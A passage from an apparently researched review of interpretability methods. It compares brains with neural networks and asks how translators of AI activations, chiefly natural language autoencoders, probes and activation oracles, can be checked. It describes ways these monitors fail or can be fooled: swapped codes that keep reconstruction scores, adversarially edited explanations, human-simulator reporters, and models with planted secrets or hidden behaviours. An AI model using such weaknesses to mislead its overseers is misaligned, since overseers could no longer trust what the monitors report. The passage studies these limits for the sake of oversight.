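The standard method requires everyone to watch the same film. A variant avoids this by using the correlations between each location's activity and activity elsewhere in the brain. Haxby and colleagues report that other people's responses identified which short segment of a film someone was watching with an average accuracy of 1.0% after matching anatomy, 10.4% with the variant and 13.7% with the standard method. Chance was below 0.1%. Rotations fitted to a feature film also worked for unrelated experiments,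 but those fitted to a narrow set of stimuli did not generalize well.

Haxby and colleagues point out that the axes of the common space are arbitrary, because applying the same rotation to every participant's data leaves everything the method preserves unchanged. Like the theorem on linear identifiability, hyperalignment matches whole spaces but does not determine which directions in them are concepts.

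### Translating between brains without shared pictures

In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) compared brain activity across people without using a shared film. They used fMRI data from eight people who each viewed up to 10,000 photographs, most of them up to three times. For each person, they trained an encoder to condense about 85,000 voxels into 128 numbers that stay similar whenever that person sees the same photograph again. They trained each encoder only on photographs that nobody else in the study had seen, and they did not use an artificial network to supply common features. They then used mini-vec2vec to find a rotation from each person's 128-number space to every other person's.

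Different random starts gave different rotations, some of them poor, so the researchers generated ten candidates for each of the 56 ordered pairs of people. They chose among these by cycle consistency. Translating from Ann to Ben and then from Ben to Cleo should give the same result as translating directly from Ann to Cleo. The agreement between two rotations P and Q is

tr(PᵀQ) / d,

where tr adds up the diagonal entries and d is the number of dimensions. It is 1 for identical rotations and close to 0 for unrelated ones. In two dimensions, suppose the map from Ann to Ben turns the plane by 30 degrees and the map from Ben to Cleo by 50. A direct map that turns it by 80 degrees scores 1, one that turns it by 140 degrees scores 0.5, and one that turns it by 170 degrees scores 0.

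The search starts with a random candidate rotation for each pair, then replaces one rotation at a time with the candidate that most improves the average agreement over all trios. It stops when no replacement helps. In 100 runs on the same candidates, 63 ended with the same selection, and the other 37 gave results that were almost as good.

Consistency alone does not show that the maps are right. If every map into Ben's space added the same wrong quarter turn and every map out of it undid that turn, all the trios would still agree. The researchers tested the maps on 515 photographs that all eight people had seen and that were not used to fit the maps. They translated one person's response to a photograph into another person's space, then ranked the second person's 515 responses by how close they were to the translated response.

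| Method | Average rank of the right photograph | Right photograph ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 258 | 0.2% |
| No translation | 189 | 0.7% |
| Best artificial network as a common space | 5.54 | 48% |
| Rotation, no shared photographs | 2.70 | 78% |
| Rotation fitted to shared photographs | 1.68 | 88% |
| Ridge regression fitted to shared photographs | 1.64 | 89% |

Combining the 56 unsupervised rotations into one consistent rotation per person improved the average rank to 2.11 and the success rate to 82%. A decoder trained to predict one person's raw voxel activity from that person's own encoding reached an average correlation of 0.43, and still reached 0.35 when given another person's translated encoding.

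The last two rows of the table best show what kind of map is needed. Regression can stretch and mix directions freely, yet it barely beats a rotation, so these people's encodings differ by little more than a rotation. When Marcos-Manchón and colleagues mapped four networks into the same brain spaces, regression did much better, with a best average rank of 5.9, compared with 13.3 for maps that preserve angles as far as possible.

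This contrast may partly come from the method. All eight encoders had the same design and training objective, which could have made the human spaces more alike, whereas the networks' activations did not pass through such an encoder. The researchers acknowledge that they have not separated the encoder's contribution from the brain's. The photographs show everyday scenes, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people share a geometry for abstract concepts like honesty.

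### Language models and their middle layers

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 recent studies that compared language models with fMRI recordings. Encoding models are the standard tool, and 22 of the studies used them. The review supports the idea that a model's middle layers resemble brain activity more than its final layers do. One of the studies suggests that, during training, the middle layers build richer representations that combine the meanings of words. The final layers may match brain activity less well because they have to pick the next token. An auditor looking for human concepts should therefore probably start with the middle layers.

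The evidence on size is less clear. One study found that prediction of brain activity improves with the logarithm of model size. Another compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, and found that the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Larger models have longer activations, which give the regression more predictors whether or not the model has learned anything. But when researchers first removed what simpler features could predict, specific linguistic properties still made a real contribution. A model trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear, also matched brains almost as well as models trained on billions.

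*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) warns against relying on such scores. It cites an influential comparison in which GPT2-XL explained 100% of the explainable variance in one dataset, and notes that models with random weights also predict brain activity well. Evidently, a model can get a perfect score without understanding language as people do. The paper proposes starting with very simple features of the text and adding more complex ones only as needed, to find the simplest set that accounts for most of the match.

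*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) applied much stricter criteria to three sets of recordings. A model had to predict brain activity better than control features did, reproduce the pattern of similarities between brains, and lose accuracy selectively when one of its mechanisms was removed. Its score also had to come close to the level of agreement between brain recordings. One control shifted the model's activations in time, so that they no longer matched the words but kept their slow rhythms. None of the 146 cases tested against the combined criteria passed. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) likewise argues that patterns of similarity across brain regions show the limits of current models.

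Jia's result does not refute the studies with high scores. Only 35 of the 414 comparisons of predictive power had a positive correlation, so the models mostly failed to predict anything in this material. Jia also tested whether brain recordings themselves could pass the similarity criterion. In one dataset, repeated recordings passed on all nine summary measures, but in another, which compared different people, the recordings passed on none, so a model's failure on that second dataset is hard to interpret.

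### Training on human similarity judgements

People's judgements are much easier to collect than brain scans. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that belongs least with the others. A vision model can do the task by finding the two pictures with the most similar activations and picking the third. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, found that standard models handle close relations, such as those between breeds of dog, better than broad ones, such as the one between a dog and a fish, which are both animals but look quite different. One model placed lizards near plants and fruit, apparently because of their texture, colour or background.

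There are too few human judgements to retrain a large model directly, so the researchers first made a teacher model. They fitted a linear map (plus a shift) to a vision model's activations so that its choices matched existing human answers about which of three pictures was the odd one out. The teacher agreed with people 61.7% of the time, and the highest possible score was 66.7% because people disagreed with each other. The researchers then used the teacher to sort a large collection of photographs into clusters, and used the clusters to pick new sets of three. For each set, the teacher gave a probability that each picture was the odd one out, and the researchers trained other vision models to reproduce these probabilities.

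The models' accuracy on new human judgements about broad categories rose from 36–57% to 66–69%. Individual people matched the majority answer 62% of the time, so the models predicted the majority better than a typical participant did. The models also became less certain on the sets that took people longer to answer. Their accuracy in classifying pictures after a single example of each class improved in 32 of 40 tests. On photographs chosen to mislead models, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. The work appeared in *Nature* in November 2025, and Google DeepMind (2025) presented it as a step towards more intuitive and trustworthy systems.

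These gains are better evidence than a similarity score, because the new structure helped with tasks that the judgements did not cover. But the benefit may not extend to every subject. When Li, Teng and colleagues trained language models on similarities between moral situations, the models' moral judgements improved only a little. Majority opinion is also a poor target for an overseer when most people are wrong.

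### Would the methods recognize a known network?

Nobody can check whether the best-scoring model of a real brain has the right mechanism. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, therefore replaced the brain with a network whose architecture they knew. They recorded 3,000 of its units at each layer and tested which of six candidate networks matched them best. One candidate had the same architecture, usually trained from a different random start, so a reliable method should have picked it every time.

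With regression, the right candidate scored highest at most layers, but in three of the networks a wrong one scored higher at several layers. For example, regression matched a network without recurrent connections to one that has them. Neuroscientists have used similar scores to argue that the brain's visual system relies on such connections. CKA always ranked the right architecture first, though sometimes by a small margin. With both methods, it was also hard to tell whether the target was a convolutional network or a transformer, because scores varied so much within each class.

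These conditions were much easier than real ones because the recordings had no noise, the right answer was among the candidates, and the sample covered a larger share of units than electrodes do. On actual recordings from monkeys, very different architectures scored almost the same in most visual areas. AlexNet, an old network, predicted the monkey brain about as well as it predicted another AlexNet.

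Han and colleagues offer an optimistic and a pessimistic reading of their results. In the optimistic reading, the methods work reasonably well, do better in deeper layers, and would improve with more natural pictures and more recorded neurons. When the researchers used every unit of the target, CKA clearly distinguished the right architecture from the others. In the pessimistic reading, scores depend so much on the pictures and the target that they reveal little about mechanism, and neuroscientists need other tests, such as stimuli designed to make two architectures respond differently.

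Mistaking one architecture for another may not matter to an overseer. Two networks could represent diamonds in the same way but compute that representation differently, and a translation would then work for both. But the results of Huang and colleagues suggest that even a fixed set of outputs doesn't fully determine the representation. They changed a network's weights in small steps that barely affected its outputs, to raise or lower its match with the monkey recordings. Its Brain-Score ranged from 0.618 to 0.719, a difference of 0.101, while seven architectures differed by only 0.074.

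Some of that range came from fitting the particular pictures and recording sites used for steering. On other pictures and sites, the range was 0.039, about half the spread between architectures. That is still large enough to make small differences in the ranking unconvincing, and it means a network can become somewhat less brain-like without any visible change in its answers.

Results also depend on the choice of measure. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) uses three scores. The first measures how well a network's activations predict brain responses, the second whether later layers match areas further from the first visual area, and the third whether they match later responses. In the data of Marcos-Manchón and colleagues, the vision model DINOv2 was the best of four networks at predicting human encodings by regression, but only third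 when the map had to preserve angles. When they used networks as a common space between people, the language model gave the highest RSA score but the worst average rank.

Regression can also hide concepts that were missing from its training data. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) shows that when a linear model is trained on features that fall into a few clusters, its predictions stay within those clusters. A decoder trained only on brain responses to animals and vehicles would tend to decode a response to something else as a kind of animal or vehicle. It could still look accurate if the test pictures came from the same categories.

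### Brain data as a guide for AI systems

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) collects proposals for using neuroscience to make AI safer. Researchers could fine-tune AI systems on brain data so that they generalize more as people do. They could try to infer the brain's own reward functions, which might help specify the goals an AI should have. They could also build detailed models of the senses and copy whatever makes human perception robust, or use neuroscience methods to interpret networks. Many of these ideas are at an early stage.

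One objection is that people are not especially safe, since they fight wars, favour their own groups and fall for manipulation. Mineault and colleagues agree that copying a human mind wholesale would copy its faults, and suggest reproducing only selected properties, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate. That requires knowing which features of brain activity produce those properties, and an encoding score does not identify them. In an early attempt with moral judgements, López-Cardona and colleagues report that fine-tuning language models on moral reasoning data or on fMRI recordings did not consistently improve either their match to brains or their performance.

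Suppose researchers found a pattern of brain activity that appears when people think a camera is faulty, and a map that predicts this pattern from an AI's activations. That would be evidence that the AI carries information about the cases people recognize as faulty cameras. If the map also preserved the relations between this concept and many others, it would rule out some rival translations that fit the labels but not those relations. The map would not show whether the AI uses the information. Researchers would have to change the activations to find out.

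Matching brains and networks also wouldn't settle what the AI's concept covers when people are mistaken. A brain scan records what a person believes, so if a thief's trick fools everyone watching the SmartVault, their brains will show the pattern for a working camera. A reporter trained to predict that pattern would be a human simulator in ARC's sense, and more accurate brain data would only make it better at predicting what people believe.

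## How can a translation be checked?

Like brain recordings, each of the other tests researchers use fails to catch some wrong translations. The table gives an example for each test, using a translator that should report whether the SmartVault's camera shows the real room.

| Test | A wrong translation that can pass |
|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activation from the translation | One that swaps "real" and "fake", paired with a reconstructor that swaps them back |
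| Predicting held-out cases | A human simulator, if people also labelled the held-out cases |
| Beating a shuffled or untrained baseline | One that reads something merely related to tampering, such as the time of day |
| Changing the activation and watching the model | One that finds a direction the model responds to but does not normally use |
| Finding a planted answer | One that recognizes traces of the planting |
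| Agreeing with another translator | One that shares the other's blind spot |

### What the round trip proves

Developers train natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to turn activations into text and then reconstruct the activations from that text. They usually judge NLAs by the fraction of variance in the original activations that the reconstructions explain (FVE). In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) proves that no FVE, however high, guarantees that a person can learn the truth from the text.

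Suppose a verbalizer correctly writes "a story about a dog" for one activation and "a story about a cat" for another. If we change the verbalizer to swap "dog" and "cat" in everything it writes, and change the reconstructor to swap them back before reading, the reconstructor will rebuild the same activations as before. The FVE will stay the same, but people who read the text will think the first activation is about a cat and the second is about a dog.

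The same holds for any relabelling σ that replaces each possible text with another and can be undone by a reverse rule σ⁻¹. Writing AV for the verbalizer and AR for the reconstructor,

AR(σ⁻¹(σ(AV(h)))) = AR(AV(h)),

so every score that depends only on the activation h and its reconstruction stays the same. A second proposition concerns a reader who uses the text to choose between several accounts of what the model is processing. With the relabelled text, this reader does exactly as well as someone who has the original text but misreads it in the matching way, taking "dog" to mean a cat. Unless the reader's success has nothing to do with what the words mean, some relabelling will change it. A helpful NLA and a misleading one can therefore have the same FVE.

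The propositions do not show that training produces such codes. A verbalizer starts from ordinary English, and training penalizes it for drifting far. Among the NLAs that people train in practice, a higher FVE might still tend to accompany more truthful text. The propositions also don't cover scores for edited explanations, such as the paraphrasing test of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. If the verbalizer and reconstructor had swapped the English words "dog" and "cat", translating the explanations into French would expose the swap, because the reconstructor would read "chat" as cat, but the test would miss a swap that both models made in every language.

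Private codes do arise in small experiments. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, generated stories and marketplace scenes by filling slots in a template, so every claim could be checked exactly. The audit changed one claim at a time and counted it as grounded if the reconstruction became clearly worse. In all five runs of standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed wording that was grounded but false. One such code appeared in a slot whose value the network had not yet read, so it could not have been reporting that value. Replacing the reconstructor with a separately trained one exposed the codes. The share of grounded claims in the affected slots fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while the true claims stayed grounded.

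The publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B has a different weakness. Dingeto audited 1,517 specific claims in its explanations of web text and found that the reconstruction depended on only about 2% of them. The true share is probably higher, because a control detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But the reconstruction score held up when the explanations were paraphrased and dropped sharply when their content words were masked, so it seems to depend on the general subject. A wrong or missing detail would then barely lower the score. An FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and a single fact, such as whether someone has tampered with a camera, might account for far less than 1%.

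### Starting from false descriptions

Before an NLA begins round-trip training, it learns from a Claude model's descriptions of texts. In the summer of 2026, researchers tested how much these descriptions matter by altering them and training NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B on the altered versions. In the main experiment, they asked Claude for false statements related to each text. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century.

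The researchers then trained the NLA in the usual way. They took its explanations for 1,000 new texts and had Claude Opus 4.8 split each explanation into claims. They counted a claim as plausible if it was true of the text, and allowed partial credit.

| Descriptions at the start | FVE before round-trip training | FVE after | Plausible claims before | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
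| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Round-trip training almost closed the gap in reconstruction, but nearly all the claims were still false. Even for the ordinary NLA, it improved reconstruction but made the claims less plausible.

Training did remove useless remarks. In one control, the researchers ended every description with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", and the sentence disappeared from the explanations within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. In another, Claude worked a love of Carthage into each description. After 100 steps, 9% of explanations still mentioned Carthage, and by the end only 0.2% did, without any affection. The researchers attribute this to the NLA having only 150 tokens, so a remark that doesn't help rebuild the activation wastes space. A false remark that varies with the activation can still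 be useful, because the reconstructor can learn what it stands for.

Part of the score may come from quoting the end of the text correctly, which tells an overseer who has the text nothing new. Claude nearly always quoted the ending correctly, even when told to write falsehoods. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each description, which deals with the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67.

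The researchers used one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the usual number of documents. They say their results cast doubt on NLAs if the results hold at larger scale. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 was much more accurate. About 64% of its claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about details. But its FVE was only 0.61, lower than that of either small NLA.

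### Held-out cases and baselines

Probes and oracles are normally tested on how well they predict new cases. This test catches a translator that has memorized its training examples, but a human simulator passes whenever the answer key comes from people with the same evidence as the humans it simulates. A translator can also pass by inferring the answer from the text around the activation. Denamganaï cites research showing that a model given only the transcript can solve existing benchmarks for tools that describe activations in words. The same research found that these tools' output often reflects their own knowledge rather than that of the model under study.

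A baseline shows how much of a score depends on the right evidence. Researchers can shuffle the evidence, as with the calibrated similarity scores for vision and language models, or run the same method on an untrained network, as in the tests of sparse autoencoders. A score well above the baseline shows that the translator has detected real information, but it may be the wrong information. In the room with the cup, a probe that reads only the lamp's brightness would easily beat a shuffled baseline.

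Denamganaï combined a shuffled baseline with a harder prediction task, in which a reader, usually another language model, had to pick out the true account of a conversation from altered versions. The reader's only evidence was the NLA's explanation of a single activation near the end of the conversation. To build the task, a language model wrote short accounts of about 100 real chatbot conversations, each account covering one aspect, such as what the user asked for. It then made up to eight altered versions of each account by changing one or two facts, for example replacing a "reality-shifting" adventure with a "time-traveling" one. An altered version was kept only if its new words were absent from the conversation and a judge with the transcript preferred the true account, whichever of the two came first.

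The basic score is the share of rivals that the reader ranks below the true account, so guessing gives 0.5. But an edited account may look edited, and a reader could then find the original with no evidence at all. To measure this, Denamganaï gave the reader an explanation from a different conversation and called the resulting score the floor. The gain is the share of the distance from the floor to a perfect score that the right evidence covers:

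(score − floor) / (1 − floor).

With the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, the reader scored 0.615 when given the right explanation and 0.563 when given the wrong one. This is a gain of 0.052 out of a possible 0.437, or 12%. In the last column of the table, a paraphrase replaced the true account so that a reader could not succeed by matching the original wording.

| Reader and evidence | Gain, original wording | Gain, paraphrased |
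|---|---|---|
| Language model, transcript | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Language model, NLA text for Qwen | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Language model, NLA text for Gemma-3-12B | 26% | 25% |
| Qwen's reconstructor, NLA text for Qwen | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Linear probe, Qwen's activation | 17.3% | 4.9% |

The explanations were much more useful for an easier task, in which the rivals were true accounts of other conversations. The language model's gain from Qwen's NLA text was then 73%. The text therefore conveys what a conversation is about but few of the facts that distinguish a true account from a close rival. This fits the training objective, which compares each explanation with one activation and never requires it to rule out an alternative.

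The reader was not ignoring the explanations, since it scored 0.976 when Denamganaï added a made-up word to both the true account and the explanation. Private codes do not explain the low gains either, because Gemma's reconstructor gained as much from the explanations of Qwen's activations as Qwen's own reconstructor did. On the explanations of Gemma's activations, Gemma's reconstructor did beat Qwen's by 12 percentage points with the original wording, so Gemma's explanations and reconstructor probably share some conventions. But both models' explanations were poor at separating close rivals. An activation oracle did no better than the NLA, with a gain of 19% on Gemma, though it received only a generic request to describe the text.

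The transcript was bound to contain the most information. Denamganaï proves that if the conversation determines a fact, an activation cannot carry more information about that fact than the conversation, and an explanation cannot carry more than the activation. The experiment shows how large the gap is. But it is a severe test of an NLA, because one activation may not hold the details, and the linear probe also recovered few of them. The reader also had only one explanation, so it couldn't look for themes that recur across tokens.

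### Finding out what caused an answer

A translator may correctly describe information in an activation that the model doesn't use. Researchers can test for this by changing the activation, and such changes provide some of the best evidence for NLAs. For example, replacing "reward" with "penalty" in an explanation led Opus 4.6 to choose odd numbers. But a successful edit supports only the edited part of the explanation. Sufficiently flexible maps also pass causal tests even on random networks, and linear maps can find directions that a model responds to but does not rely on.

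Researchers can also change the prompt, which doesn't require translating the activations. In a second experiment, Denamganaï used this method to test whether a hint had caused a model's answer. Qwen2.5-7B answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, first without a hint and then with one of four kinds of hint, such as a professor's opinion or a grading function that revealed the expected answer. If the model answers B without a hint but D when a hint points to D, the hint caused the second answer. In the matching control, the same kind of hint points to B, and the model answers B with or without it. Both transcripts show a hint followed by the answer it points to, so only the run without a hint, which the readers did not get, shows which hint made a difference.

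A reader who knew the subject could still cheat. The hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, while the control hints pointed to the model's own choice, which was often right. Saying that the hint changed the answer whenever the hint was wrong would score 0.82 on one of the two question sets. Denamganaï therefore also calculated a score using only cases where the hint pointed to a wrong option, with equal weight for hints that changed the answer and control hints, so that this strategy scores exactly 0.5.

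The activation just before the answer did contain information about whether the hint had caused that answer. A linear probe could detect this with an AUROC of about 0.73 for Qwen and between 0.76 and 0.87 for Gemma. But none of the 465 explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma at that position mentioned a hint. They described the question, its topic and the moment of answering. No reader of these explanations had a gain above 8%, with or without the trick. Qwen's explanations at the end of the hint did describe the hint, but in the same way whether or not it later changed the answer.

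The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on labelled examples of the same question, and because Denamganaï chose the position, out of nine, where it worked best. Even so, an overseer would want an NLA for this kind of fact, since it concerns the model's own processing and cannot be settled from the transcript. The result covers two fairly small models, one released NLA for each, and one type of task.

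### Planted answers

Most questions about what a model knows can't be settled by a comparison run, so researchers train models for which they already know the answer. To test whether interpretability methods find the right algorithms, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained realistic but partly artificial transformers to contain known ones. Researchers applied the same idea to knowledge and motives with the quirky models that make errors for Bob, the models with secret words and the model trained to exploit invented biases.

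Researchers can score a translation exactly if they plant a known answer in the model. Torrielli and colleagues chose the secret-word game because each model had learned one word that it never wrote, so nobody had to grade vague answers. They also found that five known words were enough to tune the sampling method that gives an oracle's answers a realistic level of confidence.

But known answers also help researchers set up the translator. In a 27-billion-parameter model, an oracle found the secret word 41% of the time when it read activations from three-quarters of the way through the model, but only 6% of the time when it read them from the middle. Torrielli and colleagues could pick the better depth because they knew the words. Someone looking for a secret that nobody planted would have to hope that the same depth works.

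Planted knowledge may also be unusually easy or hard to find. A translator could respond to traces of recent, narrow training and miss something that a model had learned gradually from a great deal of text. Denamganaï cites evidence that the way such a model is trained strongly affects how easily researchers can interpret it. The answer key is sometimes doubtful too, because many models trained to lie do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. On AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, tools that only interact with the models did better than tools that read their activations. Finding a planted secret therefore does not show that a tool read it from the activations.

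Planted answers are therefore better for rejecting a method than for approving one. If an oracle misses a planted word four times out of five, we have little reason to trust it to find subtler secrets. If it succeeds, that shows only that it can find knowledge planted in that way. We would have more reason to trust it widely if it also succeeded when different teams planted different kinds of knowledge by different methods, without telling the auditors what to look for.

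### When translators agree

Agreement between two translators is strong evidence that their answer is right if they make their mistakes for unrelated reasons. Suppose each gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question 20% of the time. Both will be wrong in 4% of cases if their errors are independent, but they may both be wrong in the same 20% if the errors have the same cause.

Independent checks are difficult to arrange. Twenty samples from one oracle share its biases, and two reporters trained on labels from the same people might both be human simulators. Even when parts are trained separately, one can make use of false text produced by another. In research that Denamganaï cites, a reconstructor made for one model could still use explanations written for another, though those explanations relied heavily on invented quotations. The switch lost the equivalent of 20–60% of the gain from reinforcement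 learning.

Disagreement is also hard to interpret. Denamganaï found that an NLA's and an activation oracle's descriptions of the same activations shared only a minority of their concepts. Both descriptions could be right, since an activation contains more than either can include.

A probe is a more independent check on an NLA because it reads the activation directly rather than through text. Dingeto proposes making this check more reliable by training the model under study with extra linear layers that predict chosen content from its activations, which keeps that content easy to read. A new probe can then test an explanation's claims about that content. In a language model with 160 million parameters, such a probe ranked true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without this training.

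Dingeto then had an adversary edit explanations to make them false while keeping their reconstruction scores high. The edits removed about 87% of the penalty the falsehoods would otherwise have caused. The probe still detected the falsehoods with an AUROC of 0.95, while the same kind of probe on an ordinarily trained model did no better than chance. The extra training made the model only slightly worse at predicting text, but the training works only for content developers chose in advance.

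### From checkable claims to uncheckable ones

Overseers mainly want to use NLAs for claims they can't check, such as that a model suspects a test. The best reason to trust these claims is that several independent kinds of evidence support them. For example, the NLA's measure of whether Opus 4.6 suspected a test changed in the expected direction in all three checks by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. It also raised few false alarms, flagging only two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts from inside Anthropic, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

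The explanations that led researchers to the faulty data behind the Russian replies are even stronger evidence, and they were not a lucky guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five conversations in which the model switched to five different languages. The language it switched to appeared repeatedly in the explanations well before the switch, and other foreign languages hardly ever appeared. A verbalizer that invented foreign users at random would not produce this pattern.

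Defenders of NLAs can also explain why false details about a text don't necessarily discredit claims about the model's thinking. An activation late in a passage may no longer hold the exact title of a Korean chronicle, so the verbalizer has to guess it. A suspicion that affects what the model does next might be much better preserved. Denamganaï also notes that an explanation full of errors can still help a reader if the claims that decide the question are true.

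Sceptics draw the opposite conclusion from the same errors. Denamganaï quotes WorkspaceBench, a 2026 evaluation which found that nearly every NLA explanation contained a claim that the surrounding text contradicted. WorkspaceBench argues that if a tool's checkable claims are largely false, people should have little confidence in its uncheckable ones. The training objective gives no reason to expect the uncheckable claims to be more accurate, since it rewards both kinds only for helping to rebuild the activation. Case studies don't show how often equally striking explanations lead to no useful finding. Even a perfect record on checkable claims wouldn't show that the uncheckable ones are true, because a human simulator would have the same record.

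The two sides are partly discussing different uses. The favourable evidence mostly concerns broad themes that recur over many tokens and comparisons between groups of transcripts, while the unfavourable evidence mostly concerns specific claims in the explanation of one activation. An NLA could therefore be good enough to show that a model suspects it is being tested more often on one benchmark than on another, yet be unreliable about what the model believes at a given moment. Comparing benchmarks this way would help Anthropic choose more realistic evaluations. The owner of the SmartVault needs to know what the model believes about one particular plan, because the question is whether that plan will fool the camera.

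Researchers can test whether trust in one kind of claim carries over to another by treating some checkable claims as if they were uncheckable. They would decide how far to trust an NLA from its claims about the text, then check whether that level of trust was justified for a different kind of claim, such as what caused an answer. On present evidence it would be much too high, since readers of Qwen's explanations did well at identifying a conversation but had almost no success with the hints.

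Denamganaï suggests a cleaner version in which researchers steer a model's activations towards a different persona while leaving the transcript unchanged. Anyone with only the transcript would have to guess which persona was active, so a reader who did better than chance must have got the information from the activations. The researchers would first have to confirm by some other method that the steering had produced the intended state, and that the steered activations were still similar enough to normal ones for the NLA to read.
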